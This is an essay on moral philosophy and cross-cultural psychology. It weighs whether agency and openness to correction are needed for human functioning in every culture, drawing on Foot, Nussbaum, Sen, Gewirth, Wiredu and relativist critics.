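# Are Agency and Openness to Correction Needed for Human Functioning in Every Culture?

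## What does it mean to say that a psychological capacity is needed in every culture?

Moral philosophers and cross-cultural psychologists disagree about whether people everywhere need the same psychological capacities to live well. Two of the capacities in dispute are *agency*, the capacity to form aims and act on them, and *openness to correction*, the capacity to notice that one may be wrong and to revise one's beliefs, aims or conduct. Universalists hold that a person who lacks these will function badly in any society. Critics reply that both are ideals of particular cultures, especially Western ones, and that Western scholars have mistaken them for human nature. Much of the dispute depends on evidence, but the evidence can't support either side until it is clear what universalists are claiming.

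Suppose a woman becomes a pharmacist because her parents chose that profession for her. One observer thinks she lacks agency because she does what her parents tell her and has never formed an aim of her own. Another thinks she has plenty of agency because she wants to do right by her family, trusts their judgement about careers more than her own, and worked hard for years to get the degree. A third might agree that she never learned to choose her own aims but see nothing wrong with her. She is cheerful, good at her job and well liked, and it isn't obvious that she would be better off if she had learned.

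All of these observers know who made the decision, so they disagree about something else. One issue is *possession*, or whether people brought up as she was have the capacity to form aims and act on them. Another is *function*, or how lacking that capacity affects people. *Form* is how people exercise the capacity, whether alone, through their parents, or together as a family. *Endorsement* is how highly a culture values it. Two cultures can differ on any of these while agreeing on the rest.

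The *invariance claim* is that people in every culture need a given capacity in order to function. Because this claim is about function rather than values, a culture's low regard for individual choice does not refute it. Sailors who knew nothing about vitamin C still got scurvy when they lacked it. Likewise, the fact that many Americans value choosing for themselves is not evidence that anyone needs to.

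Low regard for choice could still matter indirectly. Perhaps leaving a decision to their parents harms people only where everyone else expects them to make it themselves. In that case, how much a culture values choice would affect how well its members function without it, which would cast doubt on the invariance claim. But this is a causal hypothesis that doesn't follow from the fact that values differ, so it has to be tested.

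### Agency, autonomy, independence and openness to correction

Researchers do not agree on what agency is. D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024), in *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that some authors treat it as an attitude, some as a capacity for action and some as a mixture. Most definitions include control over one's life and the pursuit of one's own goals. The economist Naila Kabeer defines agency as "the ability to define one's goals and act upon them", which is close to the definition above.

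Whether the daughter counts as an agent depends heavily on the definition. For the economist Amartya Sen, agency includes effective power as well as direct control, and a person's goals may concern other people's good. On this view, a woman who takes up pharmacy for her parents' sake can be fully an agent. (On Sabina Alkire's summary of Sen, identifying agency also involves judging the value of the person's goals, so deciding whether someone has agency is partly a value judgment.) The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished personal agency, in which people choose, plan and act for themselves, from proxy agency, in which they use their relationships to get what they want, and from collective agency, in which a group pursues a shared goal. If the daughter wants a secure life and leaves the choice of route to parents who know more about it, she is exercising proxy agency. The definition used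 here deliberately covers all of these cases, since it allows people to act on their aims alone, through others or together with others.

Personality psychologists use "agency" differently, to mean one of the "Big Two" traits, the other being communion. The trait covers extraversion, openness to experience and a desire to be independent and stand apart from other people. D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn object that nobody needs these characteristics to set and pursue goals, and that the trait is closer to individualism. Their objection seems right. A researcher who measured agency in this sense would probably find less of it in collectivistic societies, though largely because of the choice of measure.

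Something similar can happen with questionnaires designed to measure agency itself. On one scale, respondents rate whether they get what they want or need by relying on their own efforts and ability. On its companion scale, they rate whether they achieve their goals by knowing when to ask others for help. The daughter could easily score low on the first and high on the second. D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn allow for proxy and collective agency in their framework, but their scales cover personal agency and success in reaching one's goals, and they built them from a survey of English-speaking adults in the United States.

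*Autonomy* is a narrower notion. The term here comes from self-determination theory (SDT), in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that all humans need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive. Autonomy in their sense is the experience of endorsing what one does, and a person can endorse a duty, or something she does at another's request. *Independence* means not relying on others or deferring to them. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish this nonreliance from autonomy, which concerns volition. The daughter is not independent, at least in her choice of career, but she is autonomous if she stands behind the choice rather than going along with it out of fear or guilt.

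Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) studied the same distinction in Chinese adolescents' decision-making in the family, a setting close to the daughter's. SDT's reply to the charge of Western bias is also based on this distinction, and cross-cultural evidence supports the reply. For example, in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, Chirkov, Ryan, Kim and colleagues (2003) reported a link between autonomy and well-being among 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States.

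Agency is also distinct from autonomy. A student who plans her revision expertly and passes every exam, but studies with dread and in fear of her father, has a good deal of agency but very little autonomy. Evidence that a lack of autonomy harms people is therefore not necessarily evidence about agency in general.

Openness to correction has several parts: noticing that one may be wrong, taking in evidence or criticism, and revising what one thinks or does. It differs from openness to experience, the personality trait. If the daughter turns out to hate pharmacy, part of being open to correction is admitting it to herself, and for her parents, listening when an aunt tells them. As with agency, the form can vary. Some families argue such things out at the table, while in others only an elder may raise them, and only in private. A father who never concedes a mistake in front of his children still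 corrects himself if he quietly stops mentioning pharmacy and pays for a different course.

### Kinds of universality

People who say that a capacity is universal can mean things of very different strength. The psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a set of levels in 2005 which many researchers still use. They depend on whether a psychological process is available to people in every culture, whether people everywhere use it for the same purpose, and whether it comes to them equally readily. From the weakest claim to the strongest:

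- A *nonuniversal* is a process that some cultures lack altogether. Doing sums on an imagined abacus is an example, since only people who have trained on an abacus can do it.
- An *existential universal* is available everywhere, but its use or its effects differ. Failure can spur people on, for instance. Heine and colleagues found in 2001 that Japanese students persisted longer at a task after failing at a similar one, whereas North American students persisted longer after succeeding.
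- A *functional universal* serves the same purpose everywhere, though people in some cultures rely on it more than people in others. Lara Aknin and colleagues claimed this status in 2013 for the emotional benefit of spending money on others.
- An *accessibility universal* serves the same purpose everywhere and comes equally readily to everyone. Judging roughly, at a glance, which of two piles is bigger is a plausible candidate.

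The invariance claim is closest to Norenzayan and Heine's functional level. A universalist can accept that Koreans and Canadians exercise agency to different degrees and in different ways, as long as it serves the same function for both. But the claim goes further than the functional level requires, because a capacity can be useful everywhere without anyone needing it. Even if giving money away makes people happier in every country, it would not follow that people who never give are harmed.

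The most serious objection to the universalists is that agency is an existential universal, meaning that everyone can form aims and act on them, but how much good this does a person depends on where she lives. This is a stronger objection than saying that agency is a nonuniversal, which some peoples lack altogether. That claim is hard to defend about people who hunt, trade and bring up children.

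Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, sorts traits by how widespread they are. Absolute universals such as language and music appear in every known population, near-universals such as the ability to make fire appear in most, and statistical universals appear above a threshold that the researcher sets beforehand. He also distinguishes psychological from behavioural universals, which is more useful here. People sing lullabies in many kinds of societies, but among the Northern Aché of Paraguay the practice seems to have died out, along with other complex traditions, after their numbers fell sharply several times. Singh thinks the psychological mechanisms behind lullabies are nonetheless universal. By the same reasoning, an ethnographer who finds a society in which no daughter ever picks her own profession has found that a behaviour is missing, but needs further evidence to conclude that a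 psychological capacity is missing too.

Biologists call the range of traits that a single genotype can produce in different environments a *reaction norm*. The severity of jealousy, for example, varies a good deal between societies, and part of that variation seems to be related to differences in parental investment and in how confident men are of paternity. Agency might well have a reaction norm too, with the same underlying capacity developing differently where parents arrange careers and marriages.

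All this supports the universalist claim about possession but does little to support the invariance claim. In one respect, it makes the invariance claim harder to test, because if every population has agency, researchers can't compare one that has it with one that doesn't and must rely on differences of degree.

### What counts as functioning badly?

A claim about what people need in order to function is unclear unless "function" is defined. In *What is positive psychological functioning?*, Martela (2025) complains that researchers use the term constantly and almost never define it. He separates three things. Subjective well-being is feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. Behavioural functioning is managing in the world by getting food, building relationships and carrying out long-term projects. Positive psychological functioning consists of the experiences and attitudes that explain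 why a person does well in those respects.

Martela then sets criteria for that last category. An element's presence must raise subjective well-being, and over the long term it must be associated with better well-being and better behavioural functioning. Both must hold for human beings in general, whatever their culture or stage of life. He takes the cultural requirement directly from Norenzayan and Heine, who provide the idea that the elements of psychological functioning should be functional universals.

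If something must be universal to count as an element of psychological functioning, then the claim that these elements are universal is true by definition and tells us nothing. Martela even writes that basic psychological needs are "by definition, universal". His account avoids this circularity because he treats the criteria as a test that a candidate can fail. He gives self-esteem as an example of a doubtful candidate. A 1999 review by Heine and colleagues concluded that the need for positive self-regard, as psychologists then conceived it, was a product of North American culture, and Martela says that researchers must specify which kind of self-regard they mean before they claim it is universal. The same test applies to autonomy, and the argument becomes circular only when somebody assumes that autonomy belongs on the list and then cites the definition as proof.

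Measurement can also introduce circularity. The psychologist Carol Ryff counts autonomy as one of six dimensions of psychological well-being, whereas SDT treats it as a cause of well-being. A researcher who measures well-being on all six of Ryff's dimensions, and then reports that people low in autonomy have low well-being, has partly correlated autonomy with itself.

The problem is more serious for agency, because Martela counts the ability to pursue long-term projects as part of behavioural functioning, and that ability is very nearly what agency is. A person with no agency would automatically fail on this measure in every culture, so the result would teach researchers nothing. They can avoid this by judging functioning by outcomes that do not have agency built into them, such as depression, physical health or whether a person's friendships last. This means setting aside the minimal version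 of the claim as true but uninformative, and testing whether people who set fewer of their own aims, or set them in a different way, do worse.

A capacity can also help people without being necessary. Martela's criteria all concern the benefits of having something. SDT's criteria for a psychological need add that frustrating the need must make people feel bad, and a *prerequisite* must meet at least that standard. Martela discusses beneficence, the sense of doing good to others. It seems to contribute to well-being independently of autonomy, competence and relatedness, but according to Martela it is still unknown whether frustrating it causes ill-being. Agency, too, could turn out to contribute to well-being without its frustration causing ill-being.

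Martela defines functioning by what is good for the individual, and acknowledges that someone might want to revisit this choice. The daughter's obedience may keep her parents' pharmacy open and her brothers in school. A critic could say that leaving those benefits out of the definition favors the individual over the family before anyone collects data.

### Where relativism comes in

That last complaint is partly moral, and in moral argument the word "relativism" covers three separate positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines descriptive moral relativism as the empirical thesis that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than whatever they agree on. Metaethical relativism is the thesis that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of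 a group. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to pass judgment on, or interfere with, the practices of people whose morality differs from one's own.

People often infer one form of relativism from another, but most philosophers think that neither descriptive nor metaethical relativism implies tolerance. Descriptive relativism concerns what cultures endorse, which doesn't settle what helps people function. If obedient daughters in some town are more often depressed than disobedient ones, that is true whether or not the town admires obedience. Metaethical relativism is more relevant, because saying that someone functions *well* is an evaluation, and a relativist will ask whose standards it relies on. Normative relativism concerns what outsiders may do. Someone who fully accepted the invariance claim would still have to decide whether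 it justified telling the daughters' parents how to behave.

### The people in the samples

The best-known empirical objection to claims of this kind is that most research subjects come from a small part of the world's population. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries. Those countries hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

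This is a serious problem if, as Henrich and colleagues argue, WEIRD people are often outliers. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. When researchers tested people in a range of societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only once one was about a fifth longer than the other. The illusion did not affect San foragers of the Kalahari. If something as basic as judging the length of a line can vary this much between societies, it is rash to assume that making one's own choices has the same effects everywhere.

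Still, this is an objection to the evidence, though critics of universalism sometimes present it as a broader one. Henrich and colleagues say they expect people in all societies to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers cannot yet tell which parts are shared and which are local. They also leave personal values out of their review because everyone already expects those to vary. The paper therefore does not directly support the view that people outside the West can function without agency. It does imply that a link between autonomy and well-being among American students is weak evidence that the same link exists elsewhere.

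Sampling more countries would help, but it would not be enough. Singh says a proper test of universality needs samples that differ in as many ways as possible, particularly in ways relevant to the trait. For agency, that would presumably mean societies that differ in who arranges marriages and jobs, how much people depend on their kin, and how much schooling they get. University students from ten countries have all been through a long, competitive education, so they may be alike in the ways that matter for agency.

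Even a clean result would need explaining. Singh points out that a trait can be found everywhere because it is innate, because it spread from one society to others, or because separate societies arrived at it independently. A trait's effects can be the same everywhere for similarly varied reasons. If people who cannot set their own course now do badly in every country that researchers visit, the reason may be human nature, or it may be that schools and labour markets have spread almost everywhere and people who wait for instructions do badly in them. The invariance claim would hold among the societies studied either way, but it would tell us much about societies organised differently only if the reason were human nature.

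## Why do universalists hold that some capacities are needed for any good human life?

One of the main philosophical arguments for universal human needs starts from what it is to be a living thing, another from human dignity, a third from the logic of acting for a purpose, and a fourth from the fact that people can understand those from other cultures. None of them starts from survey data. Only some conclude that the same capacities are needed in every culture, and they differ a good deal in how much a surprising fieldwork finding could weaken them.

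### Natural goodness

The British philosopher Philippa Foot turned to ethics in 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. The leading theories of the time treated moral judgments as expressions of attitude. She told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she thought this had to be wrong, because an argument with a Nazi could then only end in a stand-off. Her own theory, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), begins with plants and animals.

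Foot's former student Michael Thompson noticed that the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth" describes what humans are like as a kind. It can't mean that all or even most humans have 32 teeth, because very few do, and it means more than that some do. Foot and Thompson think we rely on such descriptions whenever we recognise something as alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* gives the example of eating. If an animal swallows something and is better off afterwards, that counts as eating, rather than luck, only if the stuff normally nourishes animals of its kind.

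The next premise is that these descriptions supply standards. Once we know how a species feeds, defends itself, develops and reproduces, we can judge how well a particular member is equipped to do the same. A peacock with a drab tail is defective because males need a colourful one to find a mate. A blue tit without its small patch of blue is merely unusual, because as far as Foot knew the patch does nothing for the bird. In an example from Levy (2009), a slow deer is defective even on a day when the swift one has the bad luck to end up in a trap. A defect also doesn't have to hurt the animal that has it. There is something wrong with a wolf that shares the kill without joining the hunt, even if it eats well.

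Foot judges humans in the same way, with one big difference. Other animals go for the good things they see, whereas humans "go for what they see as good". Because people act on reasons, we can judge them by how well they respond to reasons, and Foot thinks that vices are defects in how they do this. On this view, a person who couldn't form aims, or couldn't give one up when she had good reason to, would lack something that human life depends on. Foot once told a young man that "Everybody needs to think!" after he suggested that perhaps his girlfriend didn't. He had just heard her say in a lecture that talking too much is a vice because it leaves no time to think.

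Rosalind Hursthouse developed a similar view in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She asks how well a social animal's traits serve four ends: its own survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. In her account too, humans are unusual because they pursue these ends in whatever ways they can rightly see as good.

Whether Foot was right about the girlfriend is partly an empirical question, since she held that judgments about human action depend on "essential features of specifically human life". Her claim that everybody needs to think would be in serious doubt if anthropologists found a society whose members hardly ever set or revised their own aims, yet lived well and did right by one another. Fieldwork could not refute the claim that we understand living things through their kinds, because that claim concerns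 the logic of our judgments.

The part about doing right by one another matters because Foot thinks a defect can harm other people, as with the wolf that eats but doesn't join the hunt. Her argument could therefore succeed without showing that the person herself functions badly, but the invariance claim needs to show this. Suppose researchers found that women who became pharmacists on their parents' orders were as happy and healthy as everyone else, in every country. That would count heavily against the invariance claim. But Foot could still say that something was wrong with these women if, for instance, families in which nobody questions the parents tend to make terrible decisions.

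It is also unclear which circumstances count in Foot's theory. Foxes have moved into cities, where they can find food without being fast, and Foot accepted that such changes affect what a species needs. But she thought there were limits. A predator in a zoo may be better off without its fierceness, yet lacking it may still be a defect. In a town where daughters who argue with their parents lose their families' support, docility serves daughters well. A universalist and a critic will disagree about whether these daughters are more like the city foxes or the zoo predator, and it is hard to see how Foot could settle the matter without first deciding what a good human life is like.

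Bernard Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, doubted that an account of human nature could single out one kind of ethical life. Monks, traders and warriors are all human, and the traits that make someone a good monk would make him a poor warrior. Foot acknowledged this diversity, and a universalist doesn't have to claim that only one kind of life is good. Human languages are diverse too, but somebody who can't learn any language is badly off everywhere, and the same could be true of somebody who can't form aims. Still, Williams's doubt limits what an appeal to natural goodness can establish. It might show that everybody needs to think, but not that a daughter needs to choose her own profession. Parents in many societies have chosen their children's work, and we would need further evidence to conclude that the children's lives went badly as a result.

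Another objection is that some natural human traits are bad. Hostility to outsiders is widespread and may have helped some groups survive. If natural traits set the standard, a person who likes foreigners might count as defective. Foot can reply that she never equated the human good with survival and reproduction. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect but that choosing not to have them need not be, since "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". To count as part of the human good, hostility to outsiders would have to contribute to a life that people have reason to want, and being common or useful to the group isn't enough.

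This reply works, but it makes the argument rely much less on biology. The examples of peacocks and wolves may convince us that living things can have defects, but they don't establish which human traits are defects. We need a view about what is worth wanting to decide that, and cultures disagree about what is worth wanting.

### Capabilities, and whether to list them

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) argues in *Creating Capabilities* that we can learn from human nature what people could become, but must decide separately which of those things are worth becoming. She asks us to imagine a child whose upbringing has starved her capacity for cruelty. Even if cruelty is innate, nobody would call this child "mutilated and deformed", as Adam Smith called people without education. Nor would anybody say that about a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing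 on her head, an ability that is harmless and probably has some basis in human nature but is unimportant.

That disposes of the objection about nasty traits, but it means the values have to come from somewhere else. Nussbaum gets them from the idea of human dignity, and her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. All human beings who are capable of some kind of active striving have equal dignity.
2. Some living conditions give people a life worthy of that dignity, and others do not.
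3. Certain freedoms are so central that taking them away leaves a person with a life unworthy of human dignity.
4. Governments have the job of making people able to pursue a dignified and minimally flourishing life.
5. Therefore a decent political order must secure at least a threshold level of those freedoms for every citizen.

She calls the freedoms *central capabilities* and lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person uses it. For example, someone who is fasting has the capability to eat, while someone who is starving because they have no food does not.

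This distinction helps in thinking about the pharmacist. Two women might both obey their parents and take the degree, though one could have refused without losing her family and the other's parents would have thrown her out. Only the first had much of a choice. Nussbaum does not object to the first woman letting her parents decide, so the theory demands less independence than critics might expect.

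Practical reason is the capability on Nussbaum's list closest to agency, and it includes part of openness to correction. It is the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Nussbaum gives it a special role, alongside affiliation, because she thinks these two capabilities organise all the others and play a part in each of them. People who are well fed but have no say over their own health and diet are being looked after like infants. Planning a life also involves choosing and ordering the things that the other capabilities make possible. Affiliation plays a part in the other capabilities because people are social beings. A government that creates jobs without considering relationships at work hasn't done enough, and citizens have to deliberate together about every other capability on the list.

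Anthropological evidence about how satisfied people are has little effect on premises 1 to 3 of this argument, because they are moral claims. Nussbaum accepts that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without an education, but she thinks society owes them one anyway. Evidence matters more when she argues for particular items. She defends play, for example, by pointing to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework and care at home, and who lose jobs, friendships and health as a result.

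Nussbaum also discusses the work of Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who look for capabilities that tend to bring others with them and think that affiliation is one. For example, a loan spared Vasanti, an Indian woman, from having to go back to an abusive husband, and it also helped her work, make friends and take part in politics. Nussbaum's main reason for giving priority to the freedom to plan one's life is that nobody should have to live like a well-fed infant. She would keep that reason even if this freedom turned out to bring no such benefits in some societies, though she would lose another reason for giving it priority there.

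The most contestable part of the argument is its focus on individuals. Nussbaum holds that capabilities belong first of all to each person and only derivatively to groups, even where people don't think of themselves that way. A critic who believes that families are what matter will say that she has assumed the conclusion. Her answer is that governments which treat the family as a single unit never look at how each member is doing. As a point about policy this is convincing, because a family can prosper while one of its members is miserable. It doesn't prove that a woman who thinks of herself primarily as a daughter is making a mistake. But Nussbaum doesn't need to prove that, because the list only requires that the woman have other options. (Her saying that she doesn't want them may not settle much either, since people sometimes adapt their preferences to what they can get.)

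The items on Nussbaum's list are abstract, and each country specifies them through its constitution and sets thresholds that fit its history. One country might protect practical reason by having schools teach teenagers to weigh up careers. Another might let elders propose careers but give every adult child the right to refuse. But a country that gave women half as many votes as men would fall short, however old the custom was. Nussbaum also allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for a person whose cognitive disability prevents them from developing enough capacity for choice, so even on her account, acting through others can sometimes be enough.

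Amartya Sen helped found this approach, but in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) he refuses to endorse a fixed list. He argues that the right list depends on its purpose. For example, the Human Development Index, which he helped design, deliberately covers very little. Priorities also change with circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic education and health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but the internet has since made such communication important. A fixed list would also prevent the progress that comes from public argument. Feminist economists, for instance, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier lists might well have left out.

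Nussbaum and Sen disagree less about whether there are universal needs than about who should say what they are. Nussbaum calls her list a proposal that others may contest. Sen finds her use of it "extremely useful" for specifying minimal rights, and he has no doubt that some basic capabilities will appear on every relevant list in every society. She seems to have the better case when it comes to writing a constitution, because a court can't enforce an unspecified right, but his caution makes more sense for finding out what people need.

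Sen also describes a kind of freedom that is easy to miss if one looks only at capabilities. In his example, a woman called Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she wanted, but they have still violated her freedom. The same could be true of a daughter who would have picked pharmacy anyway. A researcher who asked only whether she got the career she wanted would find nothing wrong.

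Sen relies on public reasoning instead of a list. A claim about rights or capabilities has force if it can survive open and informed discussion, which has to include people from elsewhere because locals may share a prejudice. He rejects the idea that only Westerners value such discussion. Nelson Mandela, for example, recalled learning about democracy as a boy from local meetings in Mqhekezweni, where everyone who wanted to speak could. If people in some society had heard all sides, could speak freely and still saw no value in choosing for themselves, that would count against including choice among the universal capabilities, but silence under a repressive government would not. Sen doesn't say so, but his method also needs people in every society to have some agency and some openness to correction, because they must be able to state a view and change it when they hear a better one.

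### What every agent must want

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without contested premises about either nature or dignity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces his argument to *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Toddington quotes Gewirth's own summary of it. Put in the first person, it runs like this:

1. I act for purposes, and in doing so I treat them as good.
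2. Whatever my purposes are, I generally can't achieve them without freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. The reason I have this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent can say the same, so I must accept that they all have these rights too.

Gewirth thinks that acting at all commits a person to the conclusion, so anyone who rejects it contradicts herself. He does not need to assume that her purposes are selfish, Western or sensible. Even a monk trying to extinguish his desires must be alive and free to act.

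Cross-cultural evidence bears less on this argument than on the other three. Its only clearly empirical parts are the second premise and the facts that determine what well-being consists of in practice. To refute the argument, an anthropologist would have to find people who act for reasons but don't need freedom or well-being to do so, and such people are hard to imagine. Finding a society that despised individual choice would not refute it, since Gewirth could say that the society's members contradict themselves whenever they act.

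But Gewirth's argument is secure partly because its conclusion is so modest. The pharmacist's purpose may be to please her parents. She needs some freedom and well-being to do that, and Gewirth can show that she must value them, but not that she needs to choose her own profession or would be worse off if she had never learned to choose. About functioning, his argument mostly supports the minimal version of the invariance claim, which is true but uninformative.

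Gewirth also tries to derive rights, and step 4 is the weak point in that attempt. Suppose two people swim towards the last place in a lifeboat. Each needs it as much as a person can need anything, but it doesn't follow that either must think the other has a duty to let him have it. Each can consistently want the place, fight for it, and admit that the other has just as good a reason to fight. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* contains the reply that a prudent person cares about more than her current purpose, so she has to identify with the role of an agent in general. According to this reply, doing so gives her reason to claim rights to freedom and well-being, and to accept that all agents have them.

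The reply explains why a person should care about being able to act at all, rather than just about today's project. It less clearly explains why she must think other people *owe* her that ability, since the two swimmers could be entirely prudent without thinking so. And a woman who identifies with being somebody's daughter may not see why she should identify with a generic agent instead. Gewirth could answer that she can't be much of a daughter without freedom and well-being. That's true, but it shows only that she needs them.

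Step 5 is stronger. An arrogant man might claim that he has rights because he is clever, and that stupid people therefore have none. But he would still need freedom and well-being if he were stupid, and he would still want other people not to interfere with either. So if his claim rests on need, it doesn't depend on his cleverness.

The problem with step 4 applies to any argument from needs to duties. Sailors need vitamin C, but the conclusion that shipowners should provide it requires a further premise about what they owe their crews. Gewirth tries to derive this kind of premise from logic and probably fails. Nussbaum states it openly, as a claim about dignity and the job of government, which is more honest but gives a determined relativist something to reject. Even when everyone accepts the premise, needs can conflict. Poor parents in India may keep a child out of school because the family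 can't eat without the child's wages. The state of Kerala responded with flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the lost wages, a solution that neither the parents nor the government could have derived from a theory of human needs.

The invariance claim is only about needs, so the gap between needs and duties matters less to it than it might seem. The case for protecting people's choices also doesn't have to depend on that claim, because a government could protect them out of respect, whether or not people function worse without them.

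### What communication presupposes

In *Reflections on Cultural Diversity* (2005), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argues for universals in a different way. He had argued in an earlier book, *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), that people from different cultures couldn't communicate if their cultures had no universals in common. Since they do communicate, he reasoned, there must be universals. Sands (2024) stresses the role of translation in this argument. If a person can translate an idea from one language into another, speakers of the two languages must share something that makes this possible.

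According to Wiredu, all humans share two kinds of capacity. First, people everywhere survive and prosper by acting on what they perceive and infer, and they can learn from experience and try to adjust their behaviour to it. Second, because they live in societies, they must have some sense of their own interests in relation to other people's, and of the need to reconcile them. He claims only that people have the capacity to be rational, not that they always are.

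Both premises of the argument are broadly empirical. That people communicate across cultures is about as certain as anything in this debate, so the way to attack the argument is to show that this communication is shallower than it looks. *Language and the African Philosophical Traditions* contains roughly this objection: worldviews are incommensurable because natural languages encode different categories of logic at a deep level, so African thought expressed in European languages may not be authentically African. Wiredu's case would be seriously weakened if linguists established that speakers of some language drew inferences in a way that outsiders could not learn or follow.

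It would be a difficult thing to establish, though. To show that two languages have different logics, a scholar has to explain both of them to the same reader, and a reader who follows the explanation has bridged the gap. Differences that are merely large are no threat. Wiredu himself thinks that they run deep between African and Western thought. In much African thought God is a kind of cosmic architect, while most Western thinkers have described a creator who made the universe out of nothing. He wants philosophers on both sides to argue about who is right, which would be pointless if they couldn't understand each other. (He adds that a real dialogue is possible only between people who accept that they might be wrong, an idea that bears on openness to correction.)

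The argument is a good one, but it mainly supports a claim about possession, that people everywhere can reason, learn and take account of others. It is much weaker evidence about function, or about how much of this any one person has to do for herself. Two people with nothing in common but perception and inference can translate "the river is rising", and they may still have very different ideas about who should decide what a daughter does with her life. Wiredu does make a claim about function when he says that humans pursue survival and well-being by learning from experience, but a village can do this through its elders, so the claim doesn't show that each person has to do it for herself.

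Wiredu separates morality, which he thinks is the same for everyone, from custom, which varies. He bases morality on a version of the Golden Rule, under which you shouldn't act in a certain way unless you would accept others acting that way if the positions were relevantly reversed. Slavery fails this test, but he thinks polygamy passes, because a Ghanaian man about to take a second wife under the traditional rules could sincerely say that he would accept the arrangement if he were one of the wives.

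Parents who choose pharmacy as their daughter's profession could try the same test by asking whether they would have accepted their own parents choosing for them. Many would sincerely say yes, perhaps because their parents did choose for them. But this may not be the right question. They may find it harder to answer if they have to imagine being a daughter who hates pharmacy, and not just being a daughter.

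## What do cultural relativists object, and how far do the objections reach?

Few relativists deny that people in every society can form aims and change their minds. They usually object that cultures value these capacities very differently, that universalists describe them in Western terms, that functioning well can only be defined by the standards of a particular way of life, and that powerful countries have used claims about what everyone needs as an excuse to interfere. The invariance claim is that people in every culture need these capacities to function, and some of these objections weaken it much more than others.

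### Disagreement between cultures

The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict argued in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934) that cultures differ in which temperaments they treat as normal and which as abnormal. She described an island society in Melanesia where people were so afraid of poison that no woman would leave her cooking pot unattended. One man there was cheerful and liked helping people. His neighbours laughed at him and thought he was crazy. Benedict concluded that calling something normal, or morally good, amounts to saying that one's society approves of it.

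The islanders' low opinion of helpfulness shows only what they endorse. The helpful man did suffer for his good nature, but people who live in constant fear of poison don't sound as if they are doing well either. He also doesn't seem to have lacked agency, since he went on helping people who mocked him for it. Still, Benedict's example suggests the hypothesis that people function well when their character suits their society, whatever that character is. If this were true of agency, a daughter who likes making her own decisions would do badly in a town where nobody else likes making theirs.

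The anthropologist Richard Shweder has described moral differences more systematically. In a study published in 1987, he and two colleagues asked people in Chicago and in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar how wrong various acts were. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar thought it extremely serious for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, which most Americans wouldn't see as a moral matter at all. Shweder later distinguished three kinds of moral concern. The ethics of autonomy is about harm, rights and fairness to individuals, the ethics of community about the duties that come with a person's role, and the ethics of divinity about purity and a sacred order. He thinks that cultures draw on all three but give them different weights. (Autonomy in his sense is a family of moral concerns, not the experience of endorsing what one does.)

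This explains why the pharmacist's American friends might ask whether she was free to refuse, while her aunts ask whether she did right by her parents. But it doesn't show what would happen to her if she had never learned to form aims. Like Benedict's example, it is mainly evidence about what people endorse.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that cultures are not unified enough to have a single moral view, so an anthropologist who reports one has had to decide whose opinions count. Egyptians, for example, disagree about the veil. *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (Mahmood 2006) reports that most women in Cairo's mosque movement thought a woman couldn't be truly modest without a veil, while prominent secular writers also valued female modesty but thought the veil had nothing to do with it. An outsider who asked the two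 groups what Egyptian culture requires of women would get different answers, and would miss that they agree about modesty and disagree about its form.

Moody-Adams's point affects what counts as evidence. If someone tells us that daughters in a certain society don't care about choosing their own work, we should ask which daughters said so and who was in the room when they did. Her point doesn't show that differences between cultures are shallow, because two societies can both have many dissenters while most people in one think something that most people in the other reject.

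In 1947, when the United Nations was preparing its Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Melville Herskovits, another American anthropologist, objected that the proposed rights contained European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperialism. He wanted to protect colonised peoples and minorities. According to a short history of the episode in the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he was responding to a UNESCO survey and wrote in a personal capacity, though his statement later came to stand for something like the Association's official position.

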